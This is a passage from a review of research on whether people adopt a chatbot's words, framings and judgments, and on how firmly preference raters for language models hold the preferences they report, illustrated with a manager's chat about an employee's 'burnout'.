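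But a high score can arise without convergence. Suppose a tenth of all conversations are about programming. Users use "function" in 15% of their messages in these conversations, and the assistant uses it in 50%, regardless of what the other has just written. Neither side uses the word in the remaining conversations. Whenever the assistant has just written "function", the conversation must be about programming, so the chance that the user writes it next is 15%. Across all conversations, it is only 1.5%. The user's score is 0.15 − 0.015 = 0.135, and by the same reasoning the assistant's is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. These scores are close to the real figures, even though neither side influences the other in this example.

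The example also shows why the model might score three times as high as the user. A little algebra turns the user's score into

[P(both use the word) − P(user uses it) × P(assistant uses it)] / P(assistant uses it)

The model's score has P(user uses it) as its denominator instead, and the numerator is the same if the topic is the only link between the two sides. In that case, the side that uses the word more often gets the higher score. A chatbot that writes long answers will use most nouns more often than its users do. In a separate sample of WildChat conversations, the median message was 18 words for users and 271 for the model.

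A word can also count as convergence when the user introduced it. A user asks about an "error", the assistant explains the error, and the user replies that the error is still there. The last message counts as convergence toward the assistant, although the user is only repeating herself. The more a model echoes its users, the more often this will happen. Blevins suspects something similar with negations. Users converged toward ChatGPT on these (0.081), but people barely converged toward each other (−0.005 and 0.012). She suggests that ChatGPT's own score of 0.213 may have driven the users' score.

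The paper controls for neither the topic nor who used a noun first. In most languages, it includes only nouns with at least one synonym in a standard dictionary database, so that the speaker had a choice of words. But the English list includes "code", "function", "file" and "error", for which a programmer has few real alternatives. The human conversations have the same weaknesses, but the comparison is still uneven, because nearly all the Ubuntu chats concern one subject, while WildChat ranges from code to fiction, and a wider range of topics raises the score. The closeness of the two scores, 0.141 and 0.132, may therefore be partly coincidence. The function words are better evidence because they depend less on the topic, and the users' score for them also lies within the range between people.

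### How much the model follows the user

Besides these scores, a comparison with human replies supports the claim that models converge too much. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave 16 open models existing dialogues between people and had them write one speaker's lines. They compared each line with the human speaker's own line at that point. Because the person and the model were replying to the same message, this comparison largely removes differences in topic and in who used a word first.

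In 79% of the combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. In 62.5%, it matched the length of the previous message more closely than the person had. Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than those trained only to predict text, and larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones. A commercial chatbot is large and trained to follow instructions, so it may exceed human convergence by less than these averages suggest.

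Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, measured convergence in both directions in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. They compared how often each message used ten kinds of function word with the rates in the partner's previous message and in a message from an unrelated conversation. On average, the model's messages were more similar to the partner's message than to the unrelated one by 0.068, and the users' messages by 0.037.

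The model and its users differed more in when they adapted than in how much they adapted overall. The model's first reply was already very close to the user's opening message, with a difference of 0.171, and its later replies settled at a steady, lower level. Users changed slowly, by about 0.004 per turn, and only in their use of "you" and singular first-person pronouns such as "I" and "me". GPT-4o uses "I" fairly rarely, and users came to use it less too.

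People seem to talk about themselves less as a conversation goes on, which is a simpler explanation for part of this drift. Chen's team found a similar decline in "I" in recorded telephone calls between strangers. With GPT-4o, this decline happens to make users' language more like the chatbot's. The increase in similarity was small, and only 50.2% of the conversations showed one. There was no increase in conversations about code or in the 22 where users asked for advice, as the manager did, though 22 are too few to show much. The drift came mostly from a mixed group that included casual chat, role-play and brainstorming.

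Blevins measured how strongly each message responds to the one before and found no consistent change from turn to turn. She points out that the two results can both be right. Even if the strength of the response stays constant, its effects can accumulate and make the partners' language more alike.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract on 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases but linguistic style diverged in about 57%. It describes the adaptation as "AI-led" without defining the term. This could mean that the AI adapts more than users do, as in the WildChat studies, or that the AI sets the direction and users follow.

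In *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau compared answers to questions and found that language models' answers were closer to the question in meaning, while people's were closer in style. Two partners who stick to the subject will be similar in meaning even if one writes in full paragraphs and the other in fragments. The style result seems to conflict with the finding that models over-converge on style, but the studies used different measures, and a model can repeat many of its user's words without sounding like her.

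### Games in which people held back

In some laboratory games, people converged less with a language model than with another person. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 British participants play a word game with GPT-4o and with each other. Both players write a word, see what the other wrote, and try to write the same word in the next round, without reusing any earlier one. In one game, the person began with "sunshine" and the model with "cellar". Each then chose a word related to the other's first word, so the person wrote "stairs" and the model wrote "rays". They both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

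Games with the model took 8.4 rounds on average, compared with 6.4 for games between people. Participants chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was the model, whether or not they had been told it was an AI. The researchers suggest that people noticed how readily the model moved toward their words, and stayed close to their own previous words to let it do so. This would help the players avoid passing each other, but the data only partly support the explanation, because participants' words were not significantly closer to their own previous word than in games with people. Lexical entrainment also involves reusing a partner's words, which the game forbids.

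Two other teams used a more traditional task, in which partners must find names for things that have none. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, paired people with GPT-5 or with each other to describe the same abstract figures, made of triangles and squares, over five rounds. Pairs of people reused more and more of their wording, with overlap rising from about 0.23 to 0.43. Mixed pairs started at the same level but reached only 0.30. People tended to name a figure after something it resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed its shapes at length. GPT-5 also often ignored the short names that people proposed. When the researchers instructed it to be brief and use comparisons, its messages became as short as a person's, but the overlap was still lower than in pairs of people.

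Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Brennan, found much the same in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), which used GPT-5.2 and pictures of baskets. When the model gave the descriptions, it kept adding new and unnecessary words in later rounds, and the share of baskets its human partners placed correctly fell steeply from 85%. Some of these partners stopped asking for clarification. The two teams disagree about whether copies of the same model can settle on shared terms with each other. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), by some members of the two teams, examines the effect of prompts and model versions.

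### Who follows whom

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the model had different opportunities to move in each study.

| Study | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Yakura and colleagues, picture game | Kept to its assigned synonyms | Adopted many of them |
| Chen and colleagues, real conversations | Adapted to the user at once | Moved slightly closer, in pronouns |
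| Cazalets and colleagues, word game | Probably moved toward the player's words | Moved toward its words less than toward a person's |
| Jones and colleagues, abstract figures | Gave long descriptions of shapes | Proposed short names that it often ignored |

In the picture game, the chatbot spoke first and could not change its words, so any convergence had to come from the person. In ordinary conversation, the user speaks first, and if the model quickly adopts her words, she has little reason to change them. With the abstract figures, the model gave long lists of shapes, which are hard to adopt as names.

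A user can adopt some of a model's words even when the model adopts more of hers. The manager's chatbot may repeat "three weeks", "normally quick" and "tired" from her message, and so score highly for convergence, while adding one word of its own, "burnout". If she then uses that word, a count of all the vocabulary would still show the chatbot following her. For preference labels, "burnout" matters more than the total because that word came from the model.

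The laboratory evidence is strongest for cases where the model supplies a usable term before the person has settled on one. How often this happens in real conversations is unknown, because none of the studies of conversation logs separated words the model introduced from words it took from the user.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

People can also move away from a model's words, and "delve" may be an example. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped. In the last six months of the data, it was below the level expected without ChatGPT by 15% in science and technology podcasts, 30% in business podcasts, and 35% in the general sample (confidence interval 7 to 57%).

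By then, "delve" was widely known as a sign of AI-written text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it so as not to sound inauthentic. But the models had also changed. GPT-4o still favored the word, though much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo had, and GPT-5 used it less than human writers do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, attributes a similar rise and fall to the models alone. It argues that authors avoiding suspicious words would have dropped all of them, but only some declined.

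That argument is stronger for papers, which may contain text that a model wrote, than for speech. If podcasters had only stopped hearing "delve" from ChatGPT, their use of it should have returned to the old level and stayed there. A fall below that level suggests avoidance, especially in the general sample, where the word had hardly risen. Podcasters might instead have dropped the word because newer models did, although words that ChatGPT underuses did not become rarer in speech in the 18 months after its release. The estimate also becomes less certain with time, since it assumes that the comparison words would have kept tracking "delve" for more than three years.

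Other words lasted longer. "Showcase" rose and fell in the conference papers, but in podcasts it stayed above its expected level, as did "boast" and "meticulous". One would expect this pattern if models had stopped using a word that people had already adopted.

People can avoid a machine's word only if they recognize it as the machine's, and in the picture game hardly anyone did. Avoidance could affect preference labels where recognition is easy. A rater who is tired of "delve" may mark down an answer that contains it, so earlier contact with the model would make c negative for that answer. "Burnout" is unlikely to provoke this reaction, because people used it long before chatbots and it doesn't sound like AI.

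## Do a chatbot's framing and judgments come along with its words?

The experiments on vocabulary mostly used synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa", so they can't show whether a manager who starts to write "burnout" also starts to believe in it. Psychologists of dialogue have argued for decades about how sharing a word affects two people's understanding. More recently, researchers have had people work with biased AI systems and then measured the people's own judgments.

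### Why a shared word might carry a view

The conceptual pact that Brennan and Clark inferred from their card-matching studies is an agreement about how to view an object as well as what to call it. Someone who calls a shoe a "pennyloafer" proposes to treat it as that particular kind of shoe, and a partner who carries on without objecting accepts the proposal. By this account, the manager accepted a view of her employee when she read "burnout" and went on to ask about his workload. But people can accept a description for the length of a conversation without believing it.

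Pickering and Garrod (2006), in *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication*, doubt that speakers need a pact. They think people imitate a partner's language automatically. In their theory, two people understand each other when they have similar "situation models", mental pictures of who is involved, where and when, what caused what, and what everyone intends. Convergence at one level of language promotes convergence at others, and this is largely how their situation models come to match. "Burnout" would fill in the causal part of the manager's model.

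Most of the evidence for this spread between levels concerns language itself. People copy a partner's sentence pattern more when they also reuse the partner's verb. After hearing "the sheep that's red", they are more likely to use the same construction for a goat than for a knife. These results link words to grammar, and a link from words to beliefs would be a much bigger step. Pickering and Garrod think people who speak alike may come to think alike, but write that it "remains to be seen" whether this happens and how strongly.

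Pickering and Garrod's main example is a manslaughter trial over an abortion, which Danet analyzed in 1980. The prosecutor spoke of a "baby" or "unborn child" and the defendant of a "foetus". Each knew what the other was referring to, but by saying "baby" the defendant would have seemed to concede that it was a person with a legal right not to be killed. Pickering and Garrod speculate that hearing "baby" might have led the defendant to modify his position. Branigan and colleagues cite the same dispute in their 2010 review as a sign that people who share an expression probably take on its connotations too.

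The refusals are not enough to support that conclusion. Both sides were speaking in front of a judge and jury, so they had reason to avoid a word that sounded like a concession, whether or not it would have changed their own minds. They also knew the words were in dispute. The manager has no such warning about "burnout" and therefore has no reason to resist it.

There is also evidence that words can spread without their meanings. Garrod and Clark found in 1993 that children would adopt a partner's word, such as "square", but use it to mean something different, and then misunderstand each other. They proposed that children imitate by default and learn to suppress the habit as they grow up. Adults can also use the same word with different meanings. In an example from Pickering and Garrod, two people talk about "Robert" with different men in mind, until one mentions Robert's sister and the other,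 whose Robert has none, asks "Sister?" The manager might type "burnout" and mean only that he looks worn out. Nobody would notice the difference until something depended on it, such as a plan to reduce his workload.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey that included the same question.

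Among people who had the favorable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favorable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved it 0.19 the other way. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes. The posts shifted more, by about 0.5, partly because the model wrote some of the text. Still, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

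Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it argued for their own side, compared with 30% when it argued for the other side.

Mor Naaman, a member of that team, later ran a larger study with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, published in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterward, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

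The suggestions contained arguments, so participants may have learned something from them. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because they would expect arguments to persuade gradually, and the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. But one good argument can work at once, so this isn't decisive. They also consider whether people deferred to the assistant. Most participants thought it knowledgeable, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree. A third possibility is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behavior. Someone who has just written that social media keeps families in touch may conclude that she approves of it.

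The 2026 study provides a better comparison. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinion more than pre-written arguments did. If information alone explained the effect, one would expect arguments to work about as well in either form. The researchers attribute the difference to participants writing the biased views themselves. However, Science News reports that even participants who accepted no suggestions moved toward the AI's position. They may have put the suggestions into their own words, or reading one mid-sentence may have influenced what they thought of next. The manager is in much the same position as these participants, because she reads the chatbot's text and then types her own reply.

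### Judgments that shift without an argument

In other experiments, the AI gave answers without arguments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. After practicing alone, 50 participants judged 300 new sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change theirs. The correct answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but the AI said "more sad" about 65% of the time.

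The researchers were most interested in the first answers, which people gave before they saw the AI's answer for that set. "More sad" made up 49.9% of these first answers during practice and 56.3% while people worked with the AI, reaching 61.4% in the last block. Participants could not have been copying an answer they hadn't seen, so they must have absorbed the AI's tendency and applied it to new faces. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. Participants who saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person shifted less, reaching 55.3% in the last block.

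The AI had learned its bias from human labels. An earlier group of people had labeled 53% of the sets "more sad", and a neural network trained on those labels exaggerated this slight bias. Noise in the labels seems to have caused the exaggeration. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with 3% switched toward "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%, but when they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it called every set "more sad".

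Words played almost no part in this task, since the AI's only output was a choice between two labels. Another of their experiments used only pictures, showing people images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Participants then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of choices, up from 32% before, while a group that had viewed abstract patterns showed no increase. A person's judgment can therefore converge toward an AI's without their vocabulary converging too.

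*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* compares advice with and without an explanation. Participants chose character traits for men and women with the help of a simulated recommender that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or stayed neutral. Their choices became more stereotyped when the recommender reinforced stereotypes and less so when it challenged them. This happened both when GPT-3.5 supplied descriptions to explain the recommendations and in earlier experiments without explanations.

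### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

The effect matters most for a rater if it outlasts the exchange that caused it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy by a simple rule, such as whether dark cells outnumbered light ones. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on every kind of sample except one, on which it was always wrong. Participants then continued without the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the procedure but first warned some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

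| Experiment | Group | Errors in first stage | Errors in second stage, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | AI advice at first | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI at any point | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | AI advice at first | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, 243 people | AI advice at first, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI advice at first, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The percentages are error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. People without AI advice rarely made these mistakes, so the task was easy. People who had received the advice kept making them after it stopped. They also applied the AI's tendency to samples it had never advised on, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. In the first experiment in the table, they classified 2.9 of 5 such samples the AI's way, compared with 2.2 for people who had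 worked alone (d = 0.37). In the second, the difference was larger (d = 0.61). By analogy, the manager might apply "burnout" to the next tired employee without asking the chatbot.

Being aware of the AI's flaws gave people limited protection. In the 197-person experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. In the 2026 experiment, the warning barely changed how often people followed bad advice while they were receiving it. It may have helped afterwards, but the warned group's 15% did not differ reliably from either the 24% or the 6%. An earlier experiment in the same series found a clearer benefit. In the autocomplete study, according to Digital Watch, warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in opinion.

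Another precaution is to form a view before consulting the AI, and Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts first. An experiment by Vicente and Matute gives some reason to doubt that this helps. Half of the 197 participants classified 40 cell samples alone before getting the AI's advice. Their error rate then rose from 7% to 37%, the same as for people who had the advice from the beginning. Writing down a considered opinion may still protect people better than practice at classifying cells.

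All this carry-over occurred within a single session, and the 2026 task took about 13 minutes. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect they found lasts. A rater who works with one model for weeks gets far more exposure than these participants did, but also has nights and weekends away from it.

### Changing the framing alone

In most of these experiments, the AI took a position, such as that social media is bad or that a sample is diseased. A chatbot can also influence people by how it frames a question, even when it recommends nothing. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to vary the framing while keeping the chatbot's stated conclusion the same.

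Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a close version of this question in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 people decide whether to change US defense spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the subject around particular values. The researchers controlled the content to test whether framing alone could influence people's decisions. People with a value-framed chatbot changed their budget choices significantly compared with the neutral group. But when the frame clashed with a person's own values, some held to their original preference more strongly. A manager who considers burnout a fashionable excuse might react the same way, and her labels would then be biased against the chatbot's diagnosis.

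*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tests a simpler kind of framing, in which a chatbot presents one option as the existing arrangement. This raised the share of people who chose a particular 60–40 division of a budget from 14% to 51%, and the share who chose a certain college job from 53% to 70%. It had no significant effect on a choice between investments. Not all of this is necessarily irrational, since an existing arrangement can be hard to change. Burnout has a similar status in the manager's conversation after a few turns, because the chatbot has treated it as settled and any other explanation now looks like a departure.

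Neither study tests the effect of changing a single loaded word. Yakura and colleagues assigned words at random in their picture game, but "mug" and "cup" don't imply anything different about the object. A direct test would give two groups of managers the same case and the same advice, with "burnout" in one version and "exhaustion" in the other, and then ask how likely it is that work is the cause. Perhaps no one has run this experiment yet. Until someone does, the claim that the word itself changes people's views depends on theory. The evidence better supports the claim that people's views can shift during the same contact that changes their words.

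### Learning or contamination?

A shift toward an AI's view can also be an improvement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people with misconceptions about economics had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the consensus among academic economists without fabricating evidence. Someone who changes her mind in such a conversation has heard reasons that she can check, repeat or reject. If she later prefers answers that agree with the economists, her label reflects something she learned.

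As that paper's title indicates, people were harder to persuade when they perceived the model as politically biased. They seem to have discounted arguments from a source they distrusted. Warnings did not have this effect in the autocomplete study, which suggests that people there were not weighing arguments, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Glickman and Sharot show that people can also learn from an AI that gives no reasons, so a shift in judgment that no argument caused is not always contamination. They had 120 people estimate what percentage of a field of moving dots was traveling to the right. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one that overestimated by about 25 points. Again, they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their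 average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. On a common scale, these two algorithms influenced participants equally. Participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more, so asking raters whether a chatbot has affected their judgment is unlikely to reveal much.

Unlike the question about the dots, the questions raters face often have no correct answer. In those cases, one possible criterion is whether the person would still hold the judgment after seeing an alternative framing that fits the known facts equally well, regardless of how persuasive it sounds.

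The manager put the chance of burnout at 20% before the chat and 60% after it, although she had learned nothing new about her employee. Suppose someone now points out that a new baby, a sleep disorder or a second job would explain his three weeks of tiredness just as well. If her estimate drops to 30%, then three-quarters of the increase (30 of 40 percentage points) depended on her not having the alternatives in mind, and by this criterion that part is contamination. If the employee had told her that he dreaded coming to work, the alternatives would no longer fit equally well, and a higher estimate could be justified.

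The result is different when the model's term is more accurate. Suppose the manager writes that the "average" salary on her team of seven is $52,000, but this is the middle salary, and one person earns far more than the rest. The chatbot calls it the median, and she adopts the word. She also concludes that she can't infer much about the highest salary from this figure. If someone urged her to go back to "average", she could check that the average is $61,000 and keep the more accurate word. Her vocabulary and judgment have both converged toward the chatbot's, but if she then prefers an answer that says "median", nothing is wrong with her preference label.

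The criterion has at least three weaknesses. The alternative framing may affect people's judgments just because it came last. Researchers could address this by showing two groups both framings in opposite orders and checking whether their final judgments match. Errors can also persist after people see an alternative. Vicente and Matute's participants had learned the correct rule before they used the AI, and many still repeated its mistakes. So although a judgment that changes under an alternative was probably influenced by the chatbot's framing, one that persists may reflect either knowledge or habit. And on a question like abortion, people disagree about which descriptions are equally good, so researchers can't use the criterion to decide which side's vocabulary is neutral.

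The comparison the manager is asked to make includes part of the test, because Answer B, the plan for finding out what is wrong, treats the cause as an open question and might remind her of explanations she has stopped considering. But she would see it only once, next to an answer that keeps using the terms she has used for several turns.

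## How firmly do raters hold the preferences they report?

If the manager had already decided what kind of advice she wanted, several turns about burnout could have little effect on her choice between answers A and B. They could affect it much more if she formed her preference only when she saw the two answers.

### Preferences that people build when asked

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than reporting ones they already hold, and that different ways of asking can produce different preferences.

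Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when the researchers asked people the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

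Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The leading explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the odds when they choose. When the prizes were non-cash items such as restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments repeated them with stronger incentives and still found reversals. Two later teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters get plenty of repetition, but nobody can tell them afterwards which choice was right on a question like the manager's.

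Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people construct preferences from scratch mainly when a choice is unfamiliar, and become more consistent with experience. Their experiments began with students choosing between unpleasant noises. Preferences stabilized fastest when people faced real trade-offs, and repeated choices also helped. A rater's thousandth comparison should therefore reflect a firmer preference than the first. But a rater who has learned what a good answer looks like mostly from one model might develop a stable preference for that model's habits.

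On some subjects, people seem to have fairly settled preferences from the start. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value health states, found little sign that most participants formed their preferences during the exercise, though a minority may have.

### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to check how firmly raters hold their preferences is to ask them again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT history, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could easily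 be due to chance.

Suppose a person picks a given answer with probability p each time, independently of the last choice. The two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so these people behaved roughly as if they leaned 80 to 20 toward one answer. The real lean may have been stronger, because the calculation ignores that they could also call the answers "about the same" the second time. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent such a lean as a reward difference of about 1.4. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

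They distinguish this from cases where there is no preference to find. They place labels on a spectrum from genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, to non-attitudes, which are answers people give only because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were close to random. Constructed preferences lie in between, because they reflect real considerations but depend on which ones come to mind. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers failures such as misreading the task.

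Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling these apart:

| What the rater judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|
| The same item at a later time | No real preference |
| The same content in different words | A preference constructed from the wording |
| The same two answers in reverse order | A shortcut, such as favoring the first answer |
| Different items that involve the same value | No coherent position on that value |

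A rater can pass all four and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, even if the developer meant something closer to "useful in practice".

In the PRISM data, the researchers found 44 cases where a participant scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. In a typical case of a constructed preference, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could look balanced or evasive.

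The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common each type is among all ratings. Scores can also vary while the ranking stays the same, and preference labels require only the ranking. PRISM participants scored each reply alongside others, so the same greeting may look good next to one set of replies and poor next to another.

### When the rejected answer comes back

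In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone switched their choice. Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

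Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the switches. Wu notes that in a survey of moral attitudes, people caught a third to a half of the altered answers as they went along. Many people presumably already had views on those questions.

In the unnoticed trials, people's explanations fell into three groups. In 69 trials, the explanation still matched the answer the person had really chosen, so they may have remembered their reasons and barely read the page. In 71, the explanation was too vague to match either answer. In the other 42 (21% of all trials), people praised something that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. For example, one participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then defended the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific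 and accurate. These 42 trials are the best evidence that people will argue for a preference they did not have a minute earlier.

The sample was small. The switch came after the choice, so it could not have affected the label the person had just given. Participants also could not see the two answers side by side at that point, as raters often can, and they had to write something about the answer in front of them. The experiment therefore suggests that people hold their preferences weakly just after expressing them. It does not show that people lean toward the model, because the substitute was whichever answer the person had rejected, and participants had not talked with the model beforehand.

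Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. For comparison, Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the original crowdworkers. Low agreement could mean that people hold their preferences loosely, but it could also mean that they hold firm preferences that differ.

### Changing preferences on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, intervened before people chose. Participants first learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses points for each move and gains some for coins and many for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. A path can be judged by the score so far or by the quality of its decisions, meaning how close it comes to the best possible play. The two can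 conflict when a vehicle collects coins while driving away from its destination.

The researchers tried to push people toward one standard or the other, and compared them with a control group that they did not push.

| Intervention | Choices that fit the score so far, control → treated | Choices that fit decision quality, control → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number next to each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
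| Teach people the standard | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first row is the most striking because the researchers displayed the number without telling anyone to use it. That experiment had about 40 people per group, while the others had 9 or 10. In the last row, the control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices by about 10 points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no real difference. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a new wording significantly moved people toward a standard the researchers had not intended.

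All participants knew the scoring rules, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their experiment changed how people turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. A survey after the experiment supports this and indicates that raters can change their labels without being convinced. People who had learned to judge by the score so far followed that standard about three-quarters of the time, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

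A chatbot might have a similar effect by making one standard more prominent. After several turns about workload, the manager may judge a plan by how much work it takes off her employee, as the players judged a path by the number next to it. This is only an analogy, because the paths had exact scores and chatbot answers don't. But the experiments do show that what people see just before a choice can shift their choices by 20 points or more.

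### Noise and shared shifts

Raters agree with each other more often than chance predicts, which suggests that they don't invent most of their preferences from random cues. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people who compared pairs of answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. All three experts judging a pair agreed 57.8% of the time, compared with 25% if they had tossed coins. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

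Many disagreements are also mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. People who disagree with each other may still be consistent individually. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was modest, but when the same person saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, the new rating was always within one point of the old one. Rating similarity is probably easier than choosing the better answer, though.

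High agreement can also come from a bias that raters share, which doesn't average out as independent noise does. Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains examples of both shared bias and independent noise. In this dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100, and some requests had nearly the same meaning. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences canceled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people had gaps that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording moved people in a common direction, so recruiting more raters would not have removed the difference. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and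 the other maximizing power output.

The team also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. These figures probably overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6. In the paper's appendix, the verdict flips on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half votes and on 11 when only the less consistent half does, and the 18.6% may combine the two counts.

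"Inconsistent" here describes people whose ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot compared with their ratings in general. That could include a careful rater who separates mild cases from serious ones. Still, the less consistent raters were more lenient as a group, so the differences between the two halves are not just noise.

### The comparisons most open to influence

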